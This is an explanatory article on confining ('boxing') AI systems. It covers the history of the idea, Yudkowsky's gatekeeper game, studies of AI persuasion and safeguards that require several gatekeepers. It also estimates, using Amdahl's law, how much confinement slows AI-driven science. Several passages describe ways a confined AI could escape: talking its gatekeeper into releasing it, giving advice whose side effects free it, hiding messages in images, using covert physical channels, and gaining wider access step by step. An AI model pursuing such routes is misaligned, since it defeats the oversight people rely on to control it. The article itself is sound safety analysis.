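# Boxing an AI System: Confinement, Scientific Speed and the Limits of Physical Isolation

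## What it means to box an AI system

Boxing an AI system means running it cut off from the outside world except for a narrow, guarded communication channel. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody can be sure in advance what such a system would do if it could act freely, so its owners could keep it on an isolated computer, ask it questions, read the answers, and decide for themselves what to do next.

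Researchers also call boxing "confinement" or "containment", and mostly use the terms interchangeably. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote guidelines for building such containers, list all three terms as keywords for the same subject. Barrett and Baum (2016) distinguish confinement from containment in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They use "confinement" for restrictions that designers build into the AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" for anything that stops the AI from gaining the upper hand over humanity, including other AIs that restrain it.

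### A computer in a locked room

A boxed AI system might run on a computer in a locked room, with no network cable or wireless card, that people can use only through a keyboard and a screen. The box is the set of barriers between the system and the world: the walls and the lock, the lack of a network connection, the software that limits what the program may do, and the rules about what staff may carry in and out. The inputs are electricity, the training data, any reference works the developers loaded afterwards, and the questions people type. The outputs are the answers on the screen and some heat and noise.

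The gatekeeper is a person who talks to the boxed system and can decide to release it or to act on its answers. Acting on an answer lets the system affect the outside world while it stays in the box. Suppose a manufacturer asks the system for a lighter turbine alloy. The system prints a composition, the gatekeeper reads it and sends it to a foundry, the foundry casts and tests a sample of the alloy, and someone types the results back in.

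The screen in this picture is a channel, which means any route, intended or not, by which information or influence crosses the boundary of the box. Computer scientists were worrying about unintended channels before they worried about superintelligence. In 1973, Butler Lampson posed the "confinement problem" for ordinary programs, which is how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. *The AI containment problem*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, traces AI boxing back to Lampson's problem and dwells on covert channels, which are routes that a system's designers did not foresee and never meant to carry information. A part built for another purpose can carry a signal if a program controls it and someone outside can observe it.

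Boxing also covers the information that reaches the AI. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the containment literature, says that a box serves to "prevent, detect, or otherwise control" what passes between an AI and humans in either direction. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that incoming information may be restricted because facts about the outside world could help a system find and exploit weaknesses. This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants the system to do scientific work, which depends on such facts.

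Most computer security is designed to keep intruders out. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating malicious AI systems, contrasts its problem with earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, who set out five levels of security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A building that protects those numbers well from thieves can still do little to stop a program inside that is trying to reach outside systems.

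Discussions of boxing often include oracles, AI systems designed only to answer questions. An oracle is a kind of system and a box is a set of barriers, so an engineer could box a general-purpose agent or give an oracle an internet connection. In practice writers combine the two, because answering questions needs little contact with the world and a box therefore interferes less with an oracle's work than with an agent's. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes confinement part of the definition of an oracle. Armstrong considers such oracles strictly safer than general AI systems but not particularly safe, because people can still fall into traps, be manipulated, or come to depend on the answers.

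### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

Boxing is a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do. The other broad approach is to shape the goals the system actually pursues, so that it would do no harm even if it were free. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* treats confinement and off-switches as the two primary kinds of capability control. A box is in place before anybody notices trouble, whereas an off-switch helps only afterwards.

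Confinement appeals to people who distrust an AI system's goals because it does not rely on those goals being good. Developers cannot read a neural network's aims off its weights. Good behaviour under observation does not prove that the aims are good, since a hostile system would also behave well if it expected to gain by waiting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, advised in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with limited answers and no internet access rather than a general-purpose agent.

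*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, also starts from the premise that nobody knows what properties or motivations the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems will have. An AGI is a system with roughly human breadth of ability. Careful teams would test such a system before using it, but testing a system as clever as its testers may itself be dangerous, so they need somewhere safe to hold it.

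That makes the box a kind of quarantine, which serves a different purpose from the box in the turbine example. A quarantined system stays inside until its developers understand it, and then they release or destroy it. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed something similar in 2010, with AI systems first confined to simulated worlds. A box for an AI system that works as a scientist has no such end date. Quarantine delays the system's use, while permanent boxing hinders every project it works on. Most of the argument about lost advantage concerns permanent boxing.

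How do walls and goals fit together? Barrett and Baum answer with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants and that maps which failures must combine to produce a disaster. Their disaster is a superintelligence that seizes control and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence is possible through an AI's repeated improvement of itself;
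- somebody builds the first such AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it.

The tree joins these conditions with "and", so blocking any one of them prevents the catastrophe. By that logic, a box is worth having even when work on goals is going well.

Barrett and Baum give no numbers, but a made-up example shows how much the box might add. If the box and the work on goals each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. But the failures are probably related, because a system whose goals came out wrong has the most reason to work against the box. The box is therefore most likely to fail when it is needed. At worst, the box fails whenever the work on goals does, so both fail together one time in ten and the box adds no protection.

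Barrett and Baum also point out that confinement does not necessarily increase safety. They cite Goertzel and Pitt, who argued in 2012 that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes be safer. Few researchers now argue that boxing is sufficient. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the distinction between capabilities and motives, recommends capability control only as a supplement to giving the AI the right goals.

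### Degrees of boxing

Boxes vary in strength. A sandbox is a relatively weak box, a software environment that restricts what a program can reach, usually on hardware that is still connected to other machines. Developers use sandboxes every day for ordinary code as well as for AI. A virtual machine is a little stronger and gives the program a simulated computer of its own. An air gap is stronger still and means that the computer has no network connection to other computers. Even stronger boxes add the measures people tend to imagine when they hear the word "box", such as metal shielding, a private power supply and a site deep under rock.

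| Degree of boxing | What it adds | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Limits on files, programs and network addresses | Everything the rules permit, and anything a flaw in the software permits by accident |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer between the program and the real one | Permitted traffic, flaws in the simulating software, traces left on shared hardware |
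| Air-gapped computer | No network connection | Staff, portable drives, printouts, stray physical signals |
| Air-gapped computer in a shielded room | Metal that blocks radio signals | Staff, portable drives, whatever travels along the power line |
| Buried, shielded machine with its own power and one text terminal | Distance, and a single official way in and out | Questions, answers, and the effect of the answers on whoever reads them |

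Babcock and colleagues wanted their containers to guard against information leakage, cyberattacks from within and social engineering, which is the manipulation of people into breaking their own rules. The lower rows of the table help considerably with leakage and attacks but much less with manipulation, because even in the last row a person still reads the machine's text. An owner could remove the terminal too, but then nobody could consult the machine.

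Each step down the table also limits the work the system can do. A system in a sandbox may be able to search the current literature, run simulations on rented computers or order reagents. The buried machine has only the library its owners loaded, and has to wait for anything else to come through the terminal.

### From Good's docile machine to the containment papers

The British mathematician I. J. Good wanted powerful machines, and proposed to keep them safe through political control and by making them "properly 'motivated'", rather than by confining them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) foresaw "an explosive development in science", with great medical advances every month, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. He already called the machines oracles, and thought that there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent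 conflict between rival machines. He proposed teaching the machine how it was built and then asking it to design a bigger one. Six decades later, *Guillotine* treats a model's ability to inspect and alter its own code and weights as a precondition of runaway self-improvement, and looks for ways to block it.

Three years after that essay, Good published the passage that made the subject famous. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo has noted that writers who quote the passage tend to drop the proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The proviso is a condition on the machine's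 motives, and it is circular, since people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its instructions for controlling it.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, offered a way around the circle by suggesting that powerful AI systems be confined so that people could examine their results and use them safely. The machine need not be docile if people check its output before it takes effect. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and then rejected it. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical", arguing that a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it will eventually talk its way out. He separately objected to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules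 strict enough to be safe would make it plainly inferior to machines without them, and human competition would favour the dangerous ones.

For a long time the debate stayed at about this level of generality. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom discussed the oracle at length in a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, and the containment paper of 2016 moved from whether a box could hold to what a container for testing would need. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* argued in 2018 that the vocabulary of containment was still too crude for practical use. As late as 2025, *Guillotine* described itself as the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to spell out AI confinement at the level of actual computer systems. Vinge was therefore judging the idea of a box decades before anyone had designed one in detail.

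### Two ways to lose an advantage

"A boxed system loses its advantage" is a common objection, and it can mean two quite different things.

Boxing an AI system can make its science slower than it would be outside the box. The system may lose some of the benefit of its speed advantage, the factor by which it does the thinking part of a task faster than a human, whether through faster thought or through many copies working at once. Boxing adds waiting time while the gatekeeper reads, someone fetches data, or the foundry reports back. Some of that waiting would happen without the box. A furnace takes as long to fire for an unconfined system as for a confined one, and such outside steps, the parts of a project that must happen in the physical world at their own pace, slow everybody. An editorial note at the end of Good's 1962 essay already raised related doubts about an intelligence explosion.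 Some problems might stay intractable even for a very good machine, and human scientists might keep an edge in them through clues from experience that nobody can translate into machine language.

It can also mean that the owner falls behind rival organisations that do not box their systems. Vinge's remark about competition is an early statement of this problem. He was writing about rules inside the machine's mind, but the remark also applies to confinement, because if either kind of restraint makes the product worse, somebody else will sell the product without it.

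Either loss can occur without the other. A boxed system might prove theorems about as fast as an unboxed one, because proofs need no physical experiments, while its owner loses customers to a company whose system answers their email and runs their warehouses. Or boxing might halve the pace of a laboratory's research and still leave it well ahead, because its nearest competitor has nothing comparable. Knowing how long chemical reactions take helps to estimate the loss to science, but it is little help in predicting whether a competitor will leave its system unboxed. That depends more on what customers will pay for and what governments will allow.

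## The AI-in-a-box thought experiment

Most people who have heard of AI boxing know it as a story about a clever machine that persuades its guard to let it out. Vernor Vinge told one classic version in 1993 as part of his case against confinement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the other into a game in 2002. The machine escapes in a different way in each, though the two versions are easy to confuse.

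### The prisoner who thinks faster

Vinge asks readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only a limited data link to their masters outside. The masters think a million times more slowly, so a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Vinge has "little doubt" that a few years of the prisoner's time would be enough to come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

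The story gives the prisoner greater speed than the masters, but not greater wisdom. Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity". He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ in kind, and doubted that a dog could reach a human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. If the masters cannot hold a prisoner who is only faster than they are, they have less hope of holding one who is also cleverer.

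The argument depends on the prisoner's advice. The masters keep the link open because they want something from the prisoner, and they follow the advice because it helps them. It also has a side effect they did not foresee, which frees the prisoner although the masters never decide to do so. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge wrote only of "a way to escape", without saying how the escape would happen.

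Vinge presents the thought experiment as an intuition rather than a step-by-step argument. Even with years to think, the prisoner learns about the outside world only as fast as the masters supply facts. Masters who know they think more slowly than the prisoner could also refuse any advice whose effects they cannot trace, though the prisoner would then be much less useful to them.

### The gatekeeper game

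Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports, kept meeting people who proposed to seal an AI in a computer with a single communication line to its programmers. When he objected that a superhuman AI would persuade the programmers to release it, they replied that they could always say no. He offered to test this by playing the AI while the doubter played the gatekeeper. They would talk by text for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end.

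The first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, would have won $10 by holding out in March 2002, and the second, David McFadzean, would have won $20 that July. Both let Yudkowsky out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game, and says he had already followed those for the AI player.

Under those rules, the AI player may say anything within the game, including lies, but may not make real-world offers or threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist by any means, including flatly refusing and breaking character. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous device, or grants a limited internet connection, has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use either to escape. The game therefore leaves out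 the route Vinge described, in which a confined AI gets free by giving helpful advice.

Several rules take away defences that a real gatekeeper would have. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and within the game the cure is real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and may not consult friends or refer the question to a committee.

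Yudkowsky describes three later games in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, on the site Read the Sequences. People began offering him thousands of dollars, $5,000 in one example, if he could talk his way out of the box. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his overall record to three wins in five games. He stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

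Justin Corwin played far more often, running 26 games according to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*. He set no time limit and played against people he had approached himself. He got out many times, but not every time, and the wiki gives no exact count. A later player who writes as Tuxedage chose opponents by taking the highest bids and lost both games of one round. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Its stakes were $300 to play and $750 if the AI won, with the winnings going to MIRI. Other players have posted accounts of single games, some won by the AI and some by the Gatekeeper, including *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*.

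### What the usual telling assumes

Retellings of the thought experiment tend to keep the same characters, an AI and its guard. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper on whether humanity could safely read a message from aliens, supposes that the message contains an AI. People run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled bombs in place. One night, the AI speaks to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. The paper also considers cults and collapsing dictatorships as ways the AI could be released.

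That story makes six assumptions, and each of them hides something:

- There is one AI system. A real developer would probably run many copies, which could check one another's work or help one another past a barrier. Other AI systems might also read the answers before any person did.
- The system is already superhuman. This skips the period when systems are about as able as the people who build them, when a box has its best chance of holding and developers can still measure how persuasive their systems are becoming.
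- It wants to get out. The story thus settles in advance what the system is trying to do. A system with no interest in freedom might still cross a barrier that stood between it and a good score on its task, and one that was content to stay inside could do harm through its answers.
- It has a single text channel. All the danger then passes through one person's judgement, and software flaws, portable drives and stray signals drop out of view. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that even a request for pictures opens a channel, because a clever system could hide messages in them.
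- One person decides. Yet talking to the system and holding the key are separate jobs, and an owner can give them to different people. Yudkowsky's rules also set aside the opposite danger, a night janitor with a phone who has no right to release the system but is able to.
- Escape is a single event that either happens or does not. In practice owners can widen a system's access a little at a time, with a good reason for each step. They may also notice an escape and reverse it, and a helper who carries out instructions without understanding them gives the system influence while it is still in the box.

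Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept part of this criticism. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that people often take the box argument to be only about manipulating a paranoid gatekeeper. They argue more broadly that any channel wide enough to make the system useful is also wide enough for it to do harm. They add that the whole scenario now looks "quaint", because AI companies connect their systems to the internet and let them run code.

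The phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", from the debate over how fast AI will advance, uses "box" in another sense, to mean just the computer. It describes a small project that makes a breakthrough and then improves very quickly on its own, without needing the rest of the economy. The computer could be unguarded and have an ordinary internet connection. The two senses are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky also describes his part in the gatekeeper game as pretending to be "a brain in a box". The ideas are independent, since a company with thousands of staff could confine its system and a lone programmer could leave one unconfined. But someone who expects a breakthrough in a basement will find it natural to imagine a single superhuman system with one or two people in charge of it, as in the gatekeeper story.

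### What the games can prove

Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim that nothing even a superhuman AI could say would change a determined gatekeeper's mind. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and he produced two, both from people who had made roughly the same claim about themselves. The games are much weaker evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. If his five opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, his three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

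The gatekeepers were far from a random sample. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. By his account, his opponents in the three later games were mostly curious and did not seem sincerely convinced that they could not be persuaded. They also had far more money at stake. His results got worse in those games, but nobody can say whether the money or the attitude made the difference, because both changed at once. Corwin avoided part of the selection problem by approaching people himself, but they still had to agree to play, and people who enjoy long arguments about AI probably agree more readily than a security officer would.

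The rules forbid either player to reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent, so outsiders cannot examine what persuaded the losing gatekeepers. Bloom and Multicore note in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that the text of Yudkowsky's games remains unpublished. Yudkowsky kept it secret because he expected readers to say that they would not have fallen for that particular argument, and to go on believing themselves immune. Without the text, nobody can rule out more mundane explanations, such as a gatekeeper who was worried about AI and gave in because a win for the AI would make a useful warning. Yudkowsky says he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

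Accounts differ even on the stakes. According to the 2002 rules page, Yudkowsky would pay $20 if the second gatekeeper held out. A footnote on the If Anyone Builds It page describes a $20 game in which only the gatekeeper risked money, and the gatekeeper paid. The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested early on, as a partial remedy, that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve had been.

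Critics complain that a human played the AI in these games. Defenders reasonably reply that if a person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper in an evening, a superhuman persuader should succeed at least as often. Yudkowsky adds that people who cannot think of an argument that would persuade them have learned only that they failed to find one.

The games set a lower bound only under their own conditions, which favour each side in different ways. A real gatekeeper would have to hold out for months or years instead of two hours, against something better at arguing than Yudkowsky. But a real gatekeeper could also test the cancer cure, take a week to think, and know that releasing the system would have consequences. Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is about right. *The AGI Containment Problem* gives them more weight, citing the games and replications by others as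 a sign that past some level of intelligence nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and that at a higher level even its log files need careful handling. That may be sensible as a precaution, but a handful of private games cannot establish what either level is.

### How persuasive current models are

Researchers can now measure AI persuasion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with human experts, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something harmless. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

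Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions 4.7 points more than the control chat did, professional fundraising canvassers 6.9 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, 8.3 points. In the two studies that included the debaters, the AI systems moved opinions about 13.9 points, and none of the 275 human persuaders beat that average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

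These results strengthen the defenders' reply. A human playing the AI seems less capable than even models well short of superintelligence, at least at this kind of persuasion.

The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims the AI can fit into a conversation, and accuracy mattered less than quantity. This partly supports Vinge, who thought the danger lay in speed. The owner of a box controls the channel and could slow the text down, but the system would still be about as persuasive as a very good debater.

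*The AGI Containment Problem* would go further and ban two-way conversation altogether. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. The fixed messages therefore had roughly two-thirds of the conversations' effect, which suggests that an owner who bans conversation but still reads the system's reports would remove perhaps a third of its persuasive power.

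The persuasive effect also fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after one month. One commenter on a gatekeeper game that the AI player lost said they would think overnight about a real AI's offer and discuss it with other smart people, which the game does not allow. A compulsory delay before any release would give doubts time to return, although neither study measured the effect after only one night.

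None of these numbers is a probability of release. The participants had not resolved beforehand to keep their opinions, and they lost nothing by changing them. Release also requires someone to act, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The conversations did raise the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points. In the last of Hackenburg's studies, an AI that asked people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. AI can therefore persuade people to act as well as to agree, but giving up part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than breaking the main rule of one's job.

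All these experiments also put people into a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary use instead. They gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. Over eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Support shifted by about one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, shifted it by 21 points. The covert approach failed mainly because it had too few chances to persuade, since 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage it.

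The gatekeeper game resembles the single open conversation, since its rules make two people spend two hours on the question of release. A gatekeeper who spends the day asking about turbine alloys gives the system few natural openings to discuss its freedom, and a system that keeps raising the subject reveals its aim. The comparison is imperfect, because the assistant had instructions to mention basic income only in passing and at most once a session. A capable system acting for its own reasons could be more patient and more inventive. It might also have no need to mention release, if following its advice could free it, as in Vinge's house example.

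### More than one gatekeeper

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American policy institute, argue that even a superintelligence could not be sure of persuading a given person, and that each attempt would risk detection. They propose making persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorize an action, or by splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

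Requiring several people to agree to a release helps most when the system cannot reliably persuade each of them. Suppose that three people must all agree, and that the system can win over each of them three times in five, which was Yudkowsky's record. If they decide independently, it wins over all three about one time in five. If it instead succeeds with each person 99 times in 100, it wins over all three about 97 times in 100, so the requirement hardly helps. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence could persuade people this reliably. The three people would also not decide independently, since they would hear similar arguments and might persuade one another.

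That calculation leaves out the chance that somebody reports the attempt. All three must agree to release the system, but a single report can be enough to have it shut down. The two-person game does not capture this advantage for the owner, because its gatekeeper has nobody to tell.

In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, one participant passed on a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way. Prisoners face a system of checks and penalties, and the guard who hears the plea usually cannot open the front gate. Byzantine Laser suggested doing the same with AI by giving control of its outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it. The comparison is limited because prisoners are no cleverer than their guards and nobody relies on them for research such as developing new alloys.

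In 2002, Yudkowsky listed several possible variants of the experiment with a committee of gatekeepers. In one, the AI could speak privately to any gatekeeper, who could then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. He said he did not have time to run anything so complicated and left it to anyone who wanted to try.

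## How much of a speed advantage survives confinement

Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the people outside, but thinking is only part of science. Somebody also has to grow cells, fire furnaces and read instruments, so a very fast thinker in a box might spend most of its time waiting for results.

### Experiments take calendar time

In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly disputes the expectation that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers do not contain enough of the right data. Getting the data takes experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter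 than today's would still need a collider. Simulations help, but somebody has to test them against the real system, and Kelly expects that testing to run at the real system's pace.

DeBardeleben (2026), writing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. He supposes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all the scientific work a computer can do, and asks what would then hold science back. In one example, a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, AI agents generate 10,000 candidate compositions and simulations cut these to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but only two fit into the instrument schedule. DeBardeleben grants that capable AI would also get better at choosing and checking candidates, but argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has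 made.

Kelly and DeBardeleben both describe unboxed systems. Kelly's AI is on the internet, and DeBardeleben's agents can request instrument time from laboratories. Slow experiments delay unboxed systems too, so the delay due to boxing is only the extra time a boxed system takes compared with an unboxed one.

### A year inside for every day outside

A thought experiment by the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes the waiting easy to calculate. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* borrows a room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. The door opens once a day, and nothing goes in or out between openings. A year passes inside during that time, so the people there live 365 times faster than everyone else.

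Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for a room in which a year passes during one day outside. A researcher inside whose hard drive fails, or who needs the answer to one email, may have to wait most of a year, and the colleagues who would have spotted a mistake are outside. In Gwern's example, Google shuts its Android programmers in the room and they come out the next day with a year's worth of improvements. Google still has to test and review them, update its infrastructure and send the software to customers at ordinary speed.

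The general rule behind this is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, put forward in 1967 to describe computers with many processors. Let *p* be the share of a task that speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. If 40% of a project is thinking, even infinitely fast thought makes the project only 1.67 times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. The agents do the routine work, and the share that needs fresh human judgement limits the speedup. A gatekeeper's decisions about a boxed system's answers are part of that slow share.

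Gwern's room is better than a box in one respect, because everything in it speeds up, including physical processes. Wine could mature in days, and monkeys could grow old in a few weeks. A boxed computer speeds up only the thinking, so cells in a laboratory next to it would still grow at the usual rate.

### A laboratory project and a mathematical one

A small extension of the law separates the cost of the box from the cost of the world. Suppose that a project takes a human team *W* days of thinking and *E* days of outside steps, one after the other. The times are then:

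- human team: *W* + *E*
- boxed system: *W*/*s* + *E* + *n*·*d*
- unboxed system: *W*/*s* + *E*/*k*

Here *s* is the speed advantage, *n* is the number of exchanges across the boundary of the box, *d* is the number of days staff take to screen each exchange, and *k* is the factor by which free access to laboratories shortens the outside steps. If access makes no difference, *k* is 1.

The table shows two projects with made-up inputs. Both take humans 1,000 days. The system thinks 365 times faster than humans, as in Gwern's room, and each exchange takes two days to screen.

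| | Laboratory project | Mathematical project |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking (*W*) | 400 days | 990 days |
| Outside steps (*E*) | 600 days | 10 days |
| Exchanges (*n*) | 50 | 5 |
| Boxed system | 701 days (1.4 times faster than humans) | 23 days (44 times) |
| Unboxed system, *k* = 1 | 601 days (1.7 times) | 13 days (79 times) |
| Unboxed system, *k* = 3 | 201 days (5 times) | 6 days (165 times) |

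In the laboratory project, thinking time falls from 400 days to about one, but the boxed system still needs almost two years. It would finish in 740 days if it thought only ten times faster than humans, and in 700 if it thought infinitely fast. The mathematical project keeps far more of the speed advantage because it involves little waiting. The gap between the two projects is much larger than the gap between a boxed and an unboxed system in either.

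*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula. It divides the time that technology can compress by an acceleration factor, then adds the time that it cannot. Its example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. If thinking becomes 100 times faster and laboratory work stays at human speed, the project is about three times faster, taking 12.2 months. If the compressible laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster, the project is ten times faster, taking 3.6 months, most of which is spent waiting for cells to grow.

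In the terms used above, their faster laboratories give a *k* of about 3.6, close to the 3 in the table. If their system were boxed, with human-speed laboratories and the same fifty exchanges of two days each, the project would take about 15.5 months, which is 2.3 times faster than humans instead of ten times.

Those figures may overstate the speed of the fast laboratories. Hebenstreit and colleagues took the acceleration factors from the upper range of published results, many of them for single tasks under good conditions. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted judged the factor for carrying out experiments too high. If *k* is really closer to 1, boxing a system sacrifices less speed.

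The same researchers reported that thinking tasks took up 73% of the time on projects they had led, but that share includes ethics approval and publication, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people. One study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite put peer review at 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Thinking faster would not shorten an author's wait for reviewers, so some of what the researchers counted as thinking belongs with the outside steps.

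### Where the days go

In the laboratory project, physical processes take up 600 of the boxed system's 701 days. Giving the system an internet connection but no better laboratories would save only 100 days.

The box itself causes those 100 days of delay, which equal the number of exchanges multiplied by the screening time. The delay therefore grows in proportion to either one. If screening took eight days instead of two, the delay would be 400 days, and the boxed system would finish at about the same time as the human team. DeBardeleben makes the same point about supervision in general. An AI team can make thousands of decisions between human checks, and reviewing every step "would erase much of the advantage".

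Whether two days is a reasonable figure depends more on how long material waits for a reader than on how fast the reader works. Six hours of reading fits easily into one working day if someone is free to do it. The journals' experience suggests that the same six hours can take months to complete if the readers have other jobs. An owner with plenty of staff on call could keep *d* well below two.

The formula also assumes that every exchange delays the project. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the consequences of ever faster computing, explains Amdahl's law through the critical path, the chain of steps that must happen in order. Only delays on that path slow the project. If staff screen the next request while the furnace is still firing, their two days of screening add no delay.

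A fast system can also reduce the number of exchanges by asking for more at once. It has time to write a single request that covers ten experiments and lists what to do after each possible result. Cutting the exchanges from fifty to ten would cut the screening from 100 days to 20. But a request with many branches takes longer to check, and if the screening time grows in proportion, the saving disappears unless the owner checks less carefully.

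The box's largest cost in the laboratory project is the loss of the means to speed up experiments. With *k* at 3, free access to laboratories saves 400 days, four times as much as getting rid of the screening. These are some of the things an unconfined system could do and a boxed one could not:

- run instruments directly and choose the next measurement as soon as the last one arrives;
- send the same job to several laboratories at once, or find one with a free machine;
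- ask another scientist for the numbers that a published paper left out;
- notice that an experiment is going wrong and stop it early.

Results collected by Hebenstreit and colleagues suggest how much time access to automated labs can save. One robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Another ran 688 experiments in eight days, about forty times the manual rate, mainly because it handled 16 samples in parallel. A protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, and its researchers thought continuous operation could at best cut this to a week or two. Boxing an AI adds a person and a delay to this kind of experimental loop.

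An owner can recover some of the lost speed by loosening the confinement slightly. Staff could feed the system's approved plans to the owner's robots. If that halved the time spent on outside steps, the boxed laboratory project would take 401 days, or 2.5 times faster than humans. Letting the system control the robots directly would save more time, but the robots would then be another channel that someone has to guard.

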